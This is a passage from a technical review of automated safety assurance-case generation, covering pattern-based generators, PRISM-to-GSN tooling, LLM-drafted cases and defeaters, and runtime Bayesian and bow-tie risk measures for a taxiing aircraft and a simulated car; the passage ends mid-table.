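- **Expand** deals with the goals that remain. It uses the diagrams to find what each one depends on and turns every dependency into a sub-goal.
- **Link** stores finished branches, so that the generator can reuse them if the same goal comes up again.

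A goal without enough evidence is "orphaned". The generator stops at such a goal because nobody can argue for the top claim until there is new evidence.

Ramakrishna and colleagues illustrate the method with DeepNNCar, a remote-control car with a camera, a laser rangefinder (lidar) and a wheel-speed sensor. Two of these cars drive round an indoor track, and the rear car must brake automatically to keep a minimum distance from the front one.

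Building the case takes six rounds. In the first, a person writes the top claim and splits it into two modes, one for a stationary leading car and one for a moving one. The second round divides the braking goal into three functions: detecting the obstacle, measuring its distance and sending the brake command. Later rounds follow these functions down to the sensors. The generator closes the camera and lidar goals in round four and the wheel-speed goal in round five. In round six, it reuses the camera's evidence to close the last branch, on lane detection.

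Every branch now ends in evidence, so the case is complete by the method's standard, but the argument is still weak. None of the three functions in round two covers whether the car can stop within the minimum distance from its current speed. The top claim, which an expert wrote by hand, also contains a mistake. The text requires the measured distance to stay above the minimum, but the printed formula reverses the inequality. This may only be a misprint, but the generator would have decomposed the wrong claim in the same way.

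The branch about obstacle detection is more worrying, because the detector is a neural network. The evidence table lists software tests of the detector, but the worked example does not use them. It expands the detection goal into a goal about the camera and ends the branch there, with the camera's tests as evidence. Good pictures do not show that the network can recognise a car in them. The table includes an assumption to cover this gap, that the network's weights are correct, but this is close to what the case should establish.

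Ramakrishna and colleagues also calculate a confidence score for the top claim. An expert scores the features of each item of evidence. The lidar, for instance, gets 0.8 for precision up to 3 m and 0.5 between 6 m and 12 m. The method combines these into a score for the item and passes the scores up the tree. A goal gets the lowest of its sub-goals' scores if it needs all of them, and the highest if any one of them is enough.

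This causes a problem in the car's assurance case, because an OR joins the two modes. The choice may have been made because the leading car is always either stationary or moving, but the car behind has to be safe in both situations. If confidence were 0.9 for a stationary leader and 0.3 for a moving one, the top claim would get 0.9, whereas an AND would give it 0.3.

A second measure, evidence coverage, compares an item of evidence with the goal it is meant to support. If C stands for a set of claims and A for a set of assumptions, the evidence should satisfy two conditions:

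C<sub>goal</sub> ⊆ C<sub>evidence</sub>

A<sub>evidence</sub> ⊆ A<sub>goal</sub>

The evidence must support at least the goal's claim and rely only on assumptions already included in the goal. Evidence with a larger margin gets a better rating. For example, the lidar's tests cover distances up to 12 m in almost every direction. The goal about obstacle distance requires the same range but only across 30 degrees, so the tests have a wide margin in direction and none in range.

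Clear-weather images would fail the same comparison as evidence for taxiing at dusk. But the comparison measures only how well the evidence fits the goals already in the case, so every branch could rate highly even if the case had no branch about stopping distance. The measure is qualitative, and Ramakrishna and colleagues were still adding it to their method in 2020.

The tool was not yet fully functional, and its parts still had to be joined, so the car study demonstrates the method but is not an independent test of finished software. Hartsell's later dissertation, *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* (2021), builds arguments by instantiating patterns from design models and joining the results. It also presents a separate technique for estimating risk while the system runs.

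### Regenerating an argument from PRISM results

A generator can also start from the results of formal verification. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama et al., 2025) does this for a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A software "safety wrapper" supervises the robot in three modes. The robot travels at full speed in Patrol, slows down in Caution after a warning-level reading, and stops in Emergency Retrieval after a critical one.

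In the PRISM model of the mission, each move has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. After a successful move, the new reading has an 8% chance of being at warning level and a 2% chance of being critical. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote 17 properties for PRISM to check, 11 about the mission and 6 about the wrapper.

The PRISM2GSN plug-in starts whenever an engineer saves the properties file. It runs PRISM, extracts the results from the printed output and writes a GSN argument that AdvoCATE can display. The top goal is that the system satisfies the set of properties. A strategy connects this goal to a sub-goal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. Engineers don't have to copy the 17 results by hand, and when they change a formula, they get a new argument with the new result.

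As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, the plug-in monitors the property files, so if an engineer changed only the model, the case would keep the old results until somebody saved a property file again. Suppose the chance of entering a forbidden zone rose from 1% to 5% per move. With at most four moves, the upper limit for the whole mission would rise from just under 4% to about 18.5%, but the argument would still contain the earlier result.

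That result also needs a limit to compare it with. PRISM computes a number for each of the 11 mission properties, such as the probability of entering a forbidden zone. A solution that records this number does not show that the number is acceptable, so a person still has to write a claim such as "the probability is below 1%" and justify the 1%.

The formula and its English description can also differ. One of the wrapper properties, according to its description, guarantees that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is:

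P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

The formula means that, with probability 1, the reading is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode at some same moment. But more than 70% of missions in the model never have a warning-level reading, so the formula is false however well the wrapper works.

A formula that matched the English description would also be false, but for a reason more useful to an engineer. In the printed model, the navigator and the wrapper act in random order, so the robot can leave a place with a warning-level reading and take a new reading elsewhere before the wrapper has responded to the first. PRISM2GSN cannot detect the mismatch between the formula and the description because it cannot compare them.

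Abeywickrama and colleagues also used FDR to check a RoboChart model of the wrapper and found that the wrapper's state machine, which has 209 states, is deterministic and cannot deadlock. They link these results to the case by hand. After generating the argument, they also add annotations by hand for use later in the system's life. These give the runtime monitor for a goal, the confidence below which the goal must be reopened, and the estimated cost of producing its evidence again.

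In the full framework, monitors would reopen goals while the robot was working. After a change to the system, a further process would prioritise the evidence to regenerate, using the cost estimates and each claim's importance to safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design-time stage, so the annotations are not yet connected to running monitors. The inspection robot is an illustrative scenario, and they leave learned components to future work.

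### How errors spread

A working generator can ensure that each goal comes from a known pattern and a known item in the model, and that the whole case matches the model after each regeneration. This helps when a case has hundreds of elements and the design changes every week. However, the case will also reproduce any errors in the model.

If nobody had thought of the sealant strip, the design table for the taxiing aircraft would have had only two rows. The program would have generated G2 and G3, attached a report to each, and listed no gaps. It could also have added the pattern's assumption that the list of causes is complete, but it would have had no evidence for it. The open diamond under G4 exists only because a person had already identified the hazard.

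The illustrative taxiing pattern is also flawed, because it pairs each cause with a barrier but has no goal about faults that they share. For example, perception failover and the runtime monitor might both rely on the wing camera. A dirty lens could then both hide the centreline markings and disable the barrier meant to deal with hidden markings. If a manufacturer used the pattern for 30 causes on each of ten aircraft, 300 arguments would lack this goal but look complete. Reviewers who had accepted the pattern many times might well stop questioning it.

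The engineers could fix this by adding a goal to the pattern stating that no single fault both produces {cause} and disables {barrier}. They would map the goal to a query about the components that the cause and the barrier each depend on. At the next regeneration, all 300 arguments would get the new goal, and many would be open until somebody supplied the evidence. If the arguments were written by hand, somebody would have to find and correct each one.

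Some safeguards against such errors exist, and others have been proposed. In Resolute, the editor rejects references to parts that are not in the model, and a reviewer can click on a claim to see the rule or component behind it. Ramakrishna and colleagues plan to add boxes that explain why a set of sub-goals is sufficient, and propose checking finished cases automatically against formal rules. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest automating the low-impact claims and keeping people involved in the high-impact ones.

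The example of the drone with the radio bypass suggests another safeguard, which is to put a known fault into a copy of the design model and check whether the generated argument fails. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers might make perception failover depend on the same camera as the network. If the program still generated a fully supported case, they would know to fix the pattern before anyone used it on a real aircraft.

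### Whether generation saves effort

The developers of these three tools expect them to save time, but none reports how long people took with and without the tool. Ramakrishna and colleagues first hypothesize that automation lowers cost and later state that it significantly reduces time and effort, but they give no timings. *Computer-Aided Generation of Assurance Cases* claims, based on aerospace case studies, that another pattern-based generator is efficient. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* describes its experience with an automated valet parking system as preliminary and acknowledges that people must still define the patterns by hand.

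The timing comparison of ACME by Wei and colleagues comes closest to a measurement, but it had only one engineer per condition and tested none of the three generators.

Generation probably saves time overall when a team reuses a pattern often. If a pattern took 60 hours to write, review and map to the model, and each generated goal saved half an hour, the team would recover those hours after 120 goals. A family of similar aircraft could reach that number quickly, but a single prototype might never reach it. Regenerating the case after design changes would save more time.

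A fair comparison would also include review time. A program can produce a thousand goals in seconds, but an assessor cannot read them any faster than manually written ones. Teams without an up-to-date design model would also have to build and maintain one, which could easily take longer than writing the argument by hand.

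## Drafting and challenging an argument with language models

Many projects have no design model or formal argument pattern, only ordinary documents that describe the design. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives the example of an air traffic control system, whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, can draft an argument from such documents without a design model.

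A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs and may state things that are in none of the documents, whereas a query on a design model returns the same answer every time, and an engineer can inspect it. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives an illustration in which an engineer asks whether a vehicle's automated braking is safe at night. The model replies that infrared sensors make it safe, but the vehicle has none.

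### Filling in a pattern by prompt

Odu (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, a thesis from York University in Toronto, keeps the assurance pattern but replaces the queries with a prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Encode the pattern as predicates, short formal statements about its boxes and links.
2. Add information about the domain and the context, rules for reading the predicates, and sometimes a finished example.
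3. Ask the model for a case that follows the pattern.
4. Compare the result with a reference case that people wrote from the same pattern.

For the taxiing aircraft, an illustrative encoding might be:

```
For every {cause}, numbered i:
  Goal(Gi, "{cause} does not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m,
            because {barrier} prevents it")
  Solution(Sni, "{report} of a passed test on {barrier}")
  SupportedBy(Gi, Sni)
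```

Odu tried the method on five systems, including a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, an underwater vehicle and a drug-infusion pump. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and varied the kinds of extra information they received. Both models could produce assurance cases that followed the given patterns, but they sometimes got pattern-specific relationships wrong. Odu concluded that the models fell short of human experts and recommended using them only with people involved.

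Mistaking one relationship for another in a GSN pattern can be serious. One kind of link means "repeat this for every hazard" and another means "choose one of these branches". A model that confused the two could write a tidy argument that covers only one hazard.

A language model may also invent something to fill a blank. If there is no test report to support the goal about the sealant strip, a query would leave that goal open, but a language model might write "Report T3" because a report is expected there.

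One way to limit this is to have the language model extract only the table of causes, barriers and reports from the documents. Engineers would correct the table, and an ordinary program would then use it to fill in the pattern. The engineers would still have to check every row, but the program could not invent a report or drop a hazard while building the argument.

### The driving systems

An earlier York thesis, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), tested GPT-4 without a formal pattern. It first asked the model 19 questions about the rules of GSN, then had it recreate three published safety cases, including one for a lane management system. The generated cases had moderate accuracy and high semantic similarity to the originals.

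Odu then applied the predicate method to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, focusing on the component that predicts the paths of other road users. Odu carried out a hazard analysis, wrote a safety case by hand using AMLAS, and scored the generated cases against it. Odu, Belle and Wang also present this study in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*.

The reference covers only three of the six AMLAS stages: scoping, requirements and deployment. It leaves out data, learning and verification, which contain most of the reasons to trust a trained network. Even a perfect copy would therefore give an assessor little reason to believe that the network predicts paths well. It would show that a model can reproduce the parts of the argument that depend most on documents and least on test results.

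GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are now old models, so these results do not indicate how well a current model would do. Newer systems also work differently. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model, for an industrial product that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Retrieval should make the model invent less, but the model could still cite a genuine report on the wrong version of a component.

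### What similarity to a reference measures

For Apollo, Odu compared the generated text with the reference in three ways. Exact match checks whether the two texts are identical. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases they share. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning.

A small example shows what BLEU can miss. Suppose the reference contains this goal:

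*Perception failover prevents hidden markings from carrying the aircraft beyond 2 m.*

If the draft has "8 m" instead of "2 m", 11 of its 12 words match. So do 9 of 11 word pairs, 8 of 10 three-word phrases and 7 of 9 four-word phrases. The usual form of BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares:

(11/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.83

This is a high score for a claim that would let the aircraft reach the edge of the taxiway. A second draft might read, "If paint is invisible, a backup system keeps our plane within two metres of its line." It means much the same as the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. Semantic similarity would give the second draft a fairer score, but it would probably also give the "8 m" draft a high score because that draft and the reference are about the same subject.

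Similarity scores also assume that the reference is correct and complete, and neither is safe to assume about an assurance case. If the reference covered only controller malfunctions and hidden markings, a draft that added the sealant strip would score lower for the extra text, even though that addition would be its most useful part.

Both theses also rate how reasonable the generated cases are. This is a more relevant measure, but an argument can seem reasonable and still depend on a report that does not exist.

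*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found 14 works, eight of which tested model performance. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have memorized them. Most real safety arguments are also far larger than the examples in academic papers. Quizzes about notation were no better as evidence, because the answers are in manuals available online.

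Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that there was no evidence that language models have an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain. Better models may since have weakened that conclusion. To find out, experts would need to look for false facts, bad inferences and missing hazards in a case generated for an unpublished system, since a higher similarity score would not settle the question.

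### Asking a model for objections

A language model can also look for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, in an existing argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses the names in the first two rows of the table, and the name in the last row is also standard.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example for the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The nose wheel can skid, so the aircraft may go beyond 2 m even with correct estimates |
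| Undermining | Evidence | The test software recorded some failed runs as passes |
| Undercutting | An inference | Both test reports are right, but neither covers a sealant strip |

In eliminative argumentation, as in a Baconian count, people build confidence by removing doubts. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), engineers who build a purely eliminative case argue negatively, by refuting every reason why the top claim could be false. In Assurance 2.0, they normally keep the positive argument and can develop each doubt into a smaller case that confirms or refutes it. An answer can have defeaters of its own. For example, if engineers answer the sealant objection by pointing to the runtime monitor, a reviewer can object that the monitor uses the same camera.

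Viger and colleagues had a language model write defeaters in three parts: what the flaw is, where it affects the argument and why it matters. They tested this method on a car's adaptive cruise control and on the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases.

About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts, and about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent or irrelevant. The practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases. They found the suggestions easy to review and especially useful as a check after a first pass. In the user study, about 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people.

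At an adoption rate of 32%, engineers read about three suggestions for every one they add to the case. That is worthwhile if each takes a minute to review, but the adoption rate does not show that the adopted defeaters revealed serious problems. Graydon and Lehman point out that a checklist of common defeaters could provide some of the same benefit. A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same amount of time, one using the model and the other using such a checklist.

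Other published results have the same limitation. In one study that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had already written, but this comparison does not measure how useful its other suggestions were.

Viger argues that a language model's mistakes are relatively harmless when it is used to find defeaters, because a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt, whereas a hallucinated fact in a safety case creates false confidence. This is a good reason to prefer using language models to challenge safety cases rather than to write them. But answering a model's objections can also create false confidence if most of them were trivial.

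### Reviewers disagree about which defeaters are good

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how consistently two reviewers had rated Viger's defeaters. Each part of a defeater could get 0 (absent or unsuitable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

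Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of ratings on which the reviewers agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

For the "why" part in the cruise control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, when chance would give about 57%. They gave the top mark to similar numbers of explanations, 55 and 50, but disagreed on which ones deserved it. An overall figure such as Viger's 52% is therefore more believable than any individual rating, and one reviewer's ratings are a poor basis for discarding suggestions.

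Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a classifier on defeaters that both reviewers rated the same. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, is 0.84 out of 1. The classifier has learned to imitate two people on the examples where they agreed, although Rohlinger and colleagues describe such assessment as objective. It could sort a long list so that engineers read the most promising suggestions first, but it cannot determine which reviewer was right about the disputed ones.

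### Recording a defeater and its answer

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say that many defeaters in the literature amount to "unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and turned the criteria into a one-page card with six questions. The entries below apply the card to the sealant strip.

| Question | Main fields | Illustrative entry |
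|---|---|---|
| What? | Affected claim, description, source | The network mistakes sealant for the centreline; a reviewer noticed that no goal covers this |
| Why? | Reasoning, assumptions, severity | The aircraft could follow the strip beyond 2 m |
| Who? | Reviewers' expertise, tools used | A perception engineer; no language model |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of life | After runway repairs; frequency unknown |
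| Where? | Component, operating context | Perception network; dusk, wet runway |
| How? | Mitigation, its reliability and limits, remaining risk | Runtime monitor; no test report, so the defeater stays open |

The card also has a version, a date and a status, so a later engineer can see whether anyone has answered the objection. If a language model proposed the defeater, the "who" field records that.

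Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the card on a small drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. Its radar, its camera and the receiver that picks up other aircraft's position broadcasts can give conflicting readings, for instance when something partly blocks the view or when there is radar clutter. The drone then alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The recorded mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may help with glare but does nothing about radar clutter. Because the card shows the problem and the mitigation on one page, a reviewer can see that they don't match.

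Graydon and Lehman ask whether looking for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or merely repeats it. Gohar and colleagues say that fault trees identify events that contribute to hazards, whereas defeaters identify weaknesses in the argument. Their drone card identifies a weak assumption, that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but much of the rest describes a system failure that a good hazard analysis should already contain. Defeaters seem most valuable when they challenge evidence and inferences, which a hazard analysis does not normally examine.

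Gohar and colleagues have so far shown only that they can fill in the cards for different kinds of system, and leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out awkward defeaters or lists trivial ones to make its case look robust. A language model makes this easier because it can produce a hundred trivial objections with polished answers in minutes.

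### Reviewing a machine-drafted case

Someone reviewing a draft from a language model should assume that any sentence could be invented, however ordinary it looks. A practical review has four parts:

1. **Check every fact against its source.** The reviewer opens the cited document and compares the number, unit, component version and test conditions. A fact without a source stays out of the case until somebody finds one.
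2. **Check every inference against a rule.** The rule may come from an approved pattern or from a premise written beside the step. If neither exists, an engineer has to write the missing premise and defend it.
3. **Check every defeater for an answer.** The answer needs evidence of its own. Otherwise the defeater stays open, or a named person accepts the remaining risk and explains why.
4. **Check the documents for omissions.** The reviewer goes through the hazard log and the failed tests and finds the place in the case that deals with each one.

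The table applies the procedure to an invented draft for the taxiing aircraft.

| Item in the draft | What the reviewer finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failover takes 0.5 seconds, according to T2 | T2 gives 1.5 seconds | Correct the figure and recheck the claims that use it |
| Report T3 shows that the monitor detects sealant strips | T3 does not exist | Remove the reference and mark the goal open |
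| The aircraft therefore stays within 2 m | No rule covers drift before failover is complete | Add the premise and calculate the drift |
| Defeater: both barriers use the wing camera | The draft replies that the camera is "highly reliable" | Keep the defeater open and ask for evidence |

The wrong time in the first row also affects the third row. At 25 knots, the aircraft travels about 6 m in 0.5 seconds and 19 m in 1.5 seconds. If it is pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts about 0.3 m sideways in the shorter time and 1 m in the longer one. A reviewer who corrected the time but did not recheck the inference could overlook a drift that uses up half of the 2 m allowance.

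Ordinary software can do some of this work, such as confirming that each cited report exists and that the diagram is well formed. A second language model could look for unsupported statements, and *LLMs as Judges* aims to automate this kind of review. But two models trained on similar text may accept the same false statement, so the second model's approval is not independent confirmation.

After a design change, a language model can also suggest which parts of the case to review again. In preliminary tests, Viger found this effective for narrow changes, such as replacing one pattern with another throughout a case. For broader changes, the model might leave out a critical claim, so engineers should also look beyond the parts it lists.

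### Whether fluent text lowers a reviewer's guard

Graydon and Lehman show how easily a polished answer can hide a basic mistake. They searched Google for safety cases for PES, which in this field means programmable electronic systems. The automatic summary expanded the abbreviation as "Personal Protective Equipment" and mixed a competent description of claims, evidence and argument with advice about masks and gloves. An engineer would notice this mistake at once, but a wrong version number in equally polished text would not stand out.

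The concern about reviewers is plausible but needs evidence from people reviewing actual assurance cases. Graydon and Lehman say that supervising a model's output is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it, so they call for experiments. They fear that automation will make the necessary thinking harder and tempt people to take shortcuts. They also doubt that a model would save much effort, since most of the effort in an assurance case goes into thinking and the model mainly saves typing.

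A project can take two simple precautions in the meantime. Reviewers can write down their own doubts before reading the model's, so that its list does not distract them from problems that only people tend to find. A colleague can also plant known mistakes in the draft, keep a list of them and count how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers find 8 of 10 planted mistakes and 12 real ones, the draft probably contained about 15 real mistakes, of which about three remain. This estimate of the remaining mistakes is too low if the planted ones are easier to spot than the real ones, so a wrong test time copied into a fluent sentence works better than an obvious absurdity.

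## Calculating confidence during a mission

People can review an assurance case thoroughly before a mission, but the light may fade or dirt may get on the lens while the aircraft is taxiing. Nobody can reread the argument for the 2 m claim in the second or two before the aircraft strays from the centreline. Software has to reassess the claim instead, so engineers must express it as a quantity that a computer can calculate in time to act.

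The main difficulty is that the aircraft cannot directly measure its true distance from the centreline, which is largely why it needs the neural network. The software has to calculate confidence from the camera images, the network's two estimates and what engineers learned about the aircraft beforehand.

A runtime monitor checks a property or an assumption while the system operates. The simplest monitor for the 2 m limit would compare the network's distance estimate with 2 m and return true or false. If the network estimated 0.5 m when the aircraft was 2.5 m out, this monitor would report no violation.

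An assurance measure is a calculated probability that a property holds now or will hold in the near future. From the same images and estimates, it might give a 95% probability that the aircraft is within 2 m now and an 80% probability that it will be within 2 m two seconds from now. Asaadi and colleagues add that a measure can combine many sources of information, including the outputs of monitors.

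### The taxiing aircraft's Bayesian network

Asaadi and colleagues calculate their measure with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats its variables at successive moments so that the values at one moment influence those at the next. The network models the aircraft's movement rather than the assurance argument. One variable is the camera image, and the table lists the others.

| Variable | What it represents | Possible values |
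|---|---|---|
| True distance | Actual cross-track error, which nobody can observe during taxiing | 9 intervals, with boundaries at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m on each side |
| Estimated distance | The neural network's cross-track error | 6 intervals, with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 m |
| Estimated heading | The neural network's heading error | 3 intervals, with boundaries at 3 degrees on each side |
| Outlier detection | Whether the image is unlike the training data | Yes or no |

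The controller uses the two estimates to steer, so they influence the true distance at the next moment. The true distance also depends on its own previous value, because an aircraft cannot move sideways instantly.

The image is evidence of the aircraft's current position only if it resembles the images that engineers used to build the system. A runtime monitor called an out-of-distribution detector flags images that do not, and the Bayesian network then stops treating them as reliable evidence of position. The industrial partner's system diagram did not show such a detector, but Asaadi and colleagues included one because the neural network was known to handle outlying images poorly.

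Two sets of probabilities connect the variables. The first describes movement. If x is the interval that contains the true distance, and c and h are the estimated distance and heading, the prediction for the next moment is:

P(x<sub>t</sub>) = Σ P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t−1</sub>, c<sub>t−1</sub>, h<sub>t−1</sub>) × P(x<sub>t−1</sub>)

The sum runs over the nine intervals where the aircraft could have been a moment earlier. There are 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations of previous distance and estimates, and each needs its own set of nine probabilities. Asaadi and colleagues fitted these probabilities to simulated taxi runs. They built the whole model from about 37,000 images, an average of roughly 230 per combination, but an aircraft that taxis well would rarely produce the dangerous combinations.

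The second set of probabilities connects the image to the true distance. It comes from 280 decision trees, each a branching series of simple tests on the image. Asaadi and colleagues had previously modelled the neural network's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. That method needed too much computation for images.

The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven intervals within 2 m. The software forecasts it by applying the movement formula for six steps of 0.33 seconds without new observations. Asaadi and colleagues based this period of about two seconds on the time the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. At 25 knots, it would travel about 25 m along the runway in that time.

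A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the forecast matters. The aircraft is pointing away from the line, and the model has three zones instead of nine intervals. At each step, an aircraft near the line has a 20% chance of moving into the zone just inside the limit, and an aircraft in that zone has a 40% chance of crossing the limit. An aircraft that has crossed stays outside.

| Time ahead | Near the line | Just inside the limit | Beyond 2 m |
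|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.33 s | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.67 s | 32% | 30% | 38% |

A monitor that checks only the aircraft's current position would probably detect no problem, even though the aircraft has more than a one-in-three chance of being outside the limit two-thirds of a second later.

### Continue, slow down or stop

The aircraft needs a rule for acting on these probabilities, so Asaadi and colleagues treat the claim as failed when the probability of being 2 m or more from the centreline reaches 30%. In the example, the claim holds now and for the next 0.33 seconds but fails at 0.67 seconds.

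The software turns the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The command depends on the threshold and on a simple model of how likely the aircraft is to run off the side of the runway, given the measure and the aircraft's current state. The same 35% probability of a deviation could therefore lead to different commands in different states. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020), a later article by the same researchers and two others, places such measures in a wider architecture for autonomous systems with learned components.

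Engineers set the 30% threshold by judgement, as a compromise between avoiding overruns and not stopping too often. Suppose that stopping always prevents the deviation, and let S be the harm done by a stop and V the harm done by a deviation. Stopping is then worthwhile when the probability of a deviation is greater than S/V, so a threshold of 30% is right only if a deviation is about three times as bad as a stop. That may be reasonable for crossing the 2 m limit on a wide runway, but the threshold would be far too lenient for leaving the pavement.

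The threshold has a more serious weakness when the model has no useful information. Asaadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that their model gives all nine intervals equal probability when the observations are unlike the data used to build it. But only two of the nine intervals are beyond 2 m, so the probability of a deviation is 2/9, or about 22%. Under the 30% rule, the claim still holds even though the model's output gives no indication of where the aircraft is. Engineers could fix this by making the aircraft slow down whenever the probabilities are nearly equal.

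### Violations caught and false alarms

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model on images from simulated taxi runs at constant speed. They compared it with the neural network's distance estimate alone, which indicates a violation when it reaches 2 m.

A positive case in their results is one where the aircraft really is within bounds. Sensitivity is therefore the share of in-bounds cases that a method recognises, and specificity is the share of violations that it detects. Readers used to medical tests, where a positive result usually means something is wrong, could easily mistake one figure for the other.

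| Neural network trained in | Test conditions | In-bounds cases recognised: estimate alone | In-bounds cases recognised: Bayesian model | Violations caught: estimate alone | Violations caught: Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 83% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
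| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 100% | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 100% | 98% | 20% | 80% |

The neural network had trained only in clear weather, and in the overcast test at 12:15 p.m. its estimate almost never reached 2 m when the aircraft was out of bounds. The Bayesian model caught 99% of these violations, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of in-bounds cases.

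Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on how often real violations occur. If the aircraft were out of bounds in 50 of 1,000 images, the model would detect almost all 50 but also raise 190 false alarms. Only about one alarm in five would be correct, so an aircraft that stopped at every alarm would make little progress.

In clear weather at 11:45 a.m., the model still missed a fifth of the violations. The earlier calculation that reduced the testing needed for the taxiing aircraft assumed that the guard misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous errors. The Bayesian model would come close to that rate in the overcast test but would be far from it in the clear one.

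Part of the improvement may come from checking one learned component against another. The decision trees were fitted to runway images and true distances, so the comparison is partly between two interpretations of the same image. This can be a useful safeguard, but a dirty lens could mislead both components, and the trees learned from the same simulator that supplied the test images.

Asaadi and colleagues are only "cautiously optimistic" about the model and acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive. They ran all the tests on one flight simulator, with a handful of combinations of weather and time, and could not get as much useful data as they wanted.

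### Updating a bow-tie diagram during a drive

Engineers who already have a bow-tie diagram can use it to calculate risk instead of building a separate model for each claim. In the method of Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, each cause has a rate and each barrier has a probability of success, and both can change with the weather, known faults and monitor outputs. For a given state s, the rate of the hazardous event at the knot of the diagram is:

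R<sub>event</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>j</sub> [R<sub>j</sub>(s) × Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>(s))]

R<sub>j</sub> is the rate of cause j, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that barrier i against that cause works. The rate of the final consequence is the result multiplied by the probability that the remaining barriers fail.

The main test system is a simulated car that must avoid pedestrians and other vehicles. The first barrier is a neural network that plans the car's path and speed from camera images. The last barrier is automatic emergency braking, which engages if the car still approaches an obstruction too fast. The braking's probability of success falls from 83% in the lightest precipitation to about 6% in the heaviest, and to zero if the radar fails.

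Suppose that a pedestrian and a vehicle each get in the way once a minute and that the neural network deals with 80% of them. The car then approaches an obstruction too fast 0.4 times a minute. In the lightest precipitation, the collision rate is 0.4 × 0.17, or about 0.07 a minute. In the heaviest, it is about 0.38 a minute, which gives a 31% chance of at least one collision in the next minute. If the collision rate exceeds a preset limit, the software can mark the related goal in the assurance case as invalid and stop the car.

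To estimate how well a barrier works, Hartsell and colleagues simulate scenes with only one cause. If the hazardous event occurs in k of n scenes, they estimate the barrier's probability of success as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if the event occurs in 19 of 98 scenes, the estimate is 80%. They make a separate estimate for each condition, such as a blurred left camera, and combine the estimates as if the conditions were independent. This greatly reduces the data needed, since six yes-or-no camera warnings alone have 64 combinations.

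The method also assumes that barriers do not share causes of failure. Two barriers that used the same camera would break this assumption. If each fails 10% of the time, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if they always fail together because of the camera, the true chance is 10%.

Hartsell and colleagues compared estimated and actual collisions in 608 simulated scenes. The table shows averages for six sets of conditions, from mild to severe, with 20 runs each.

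| Conditions | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
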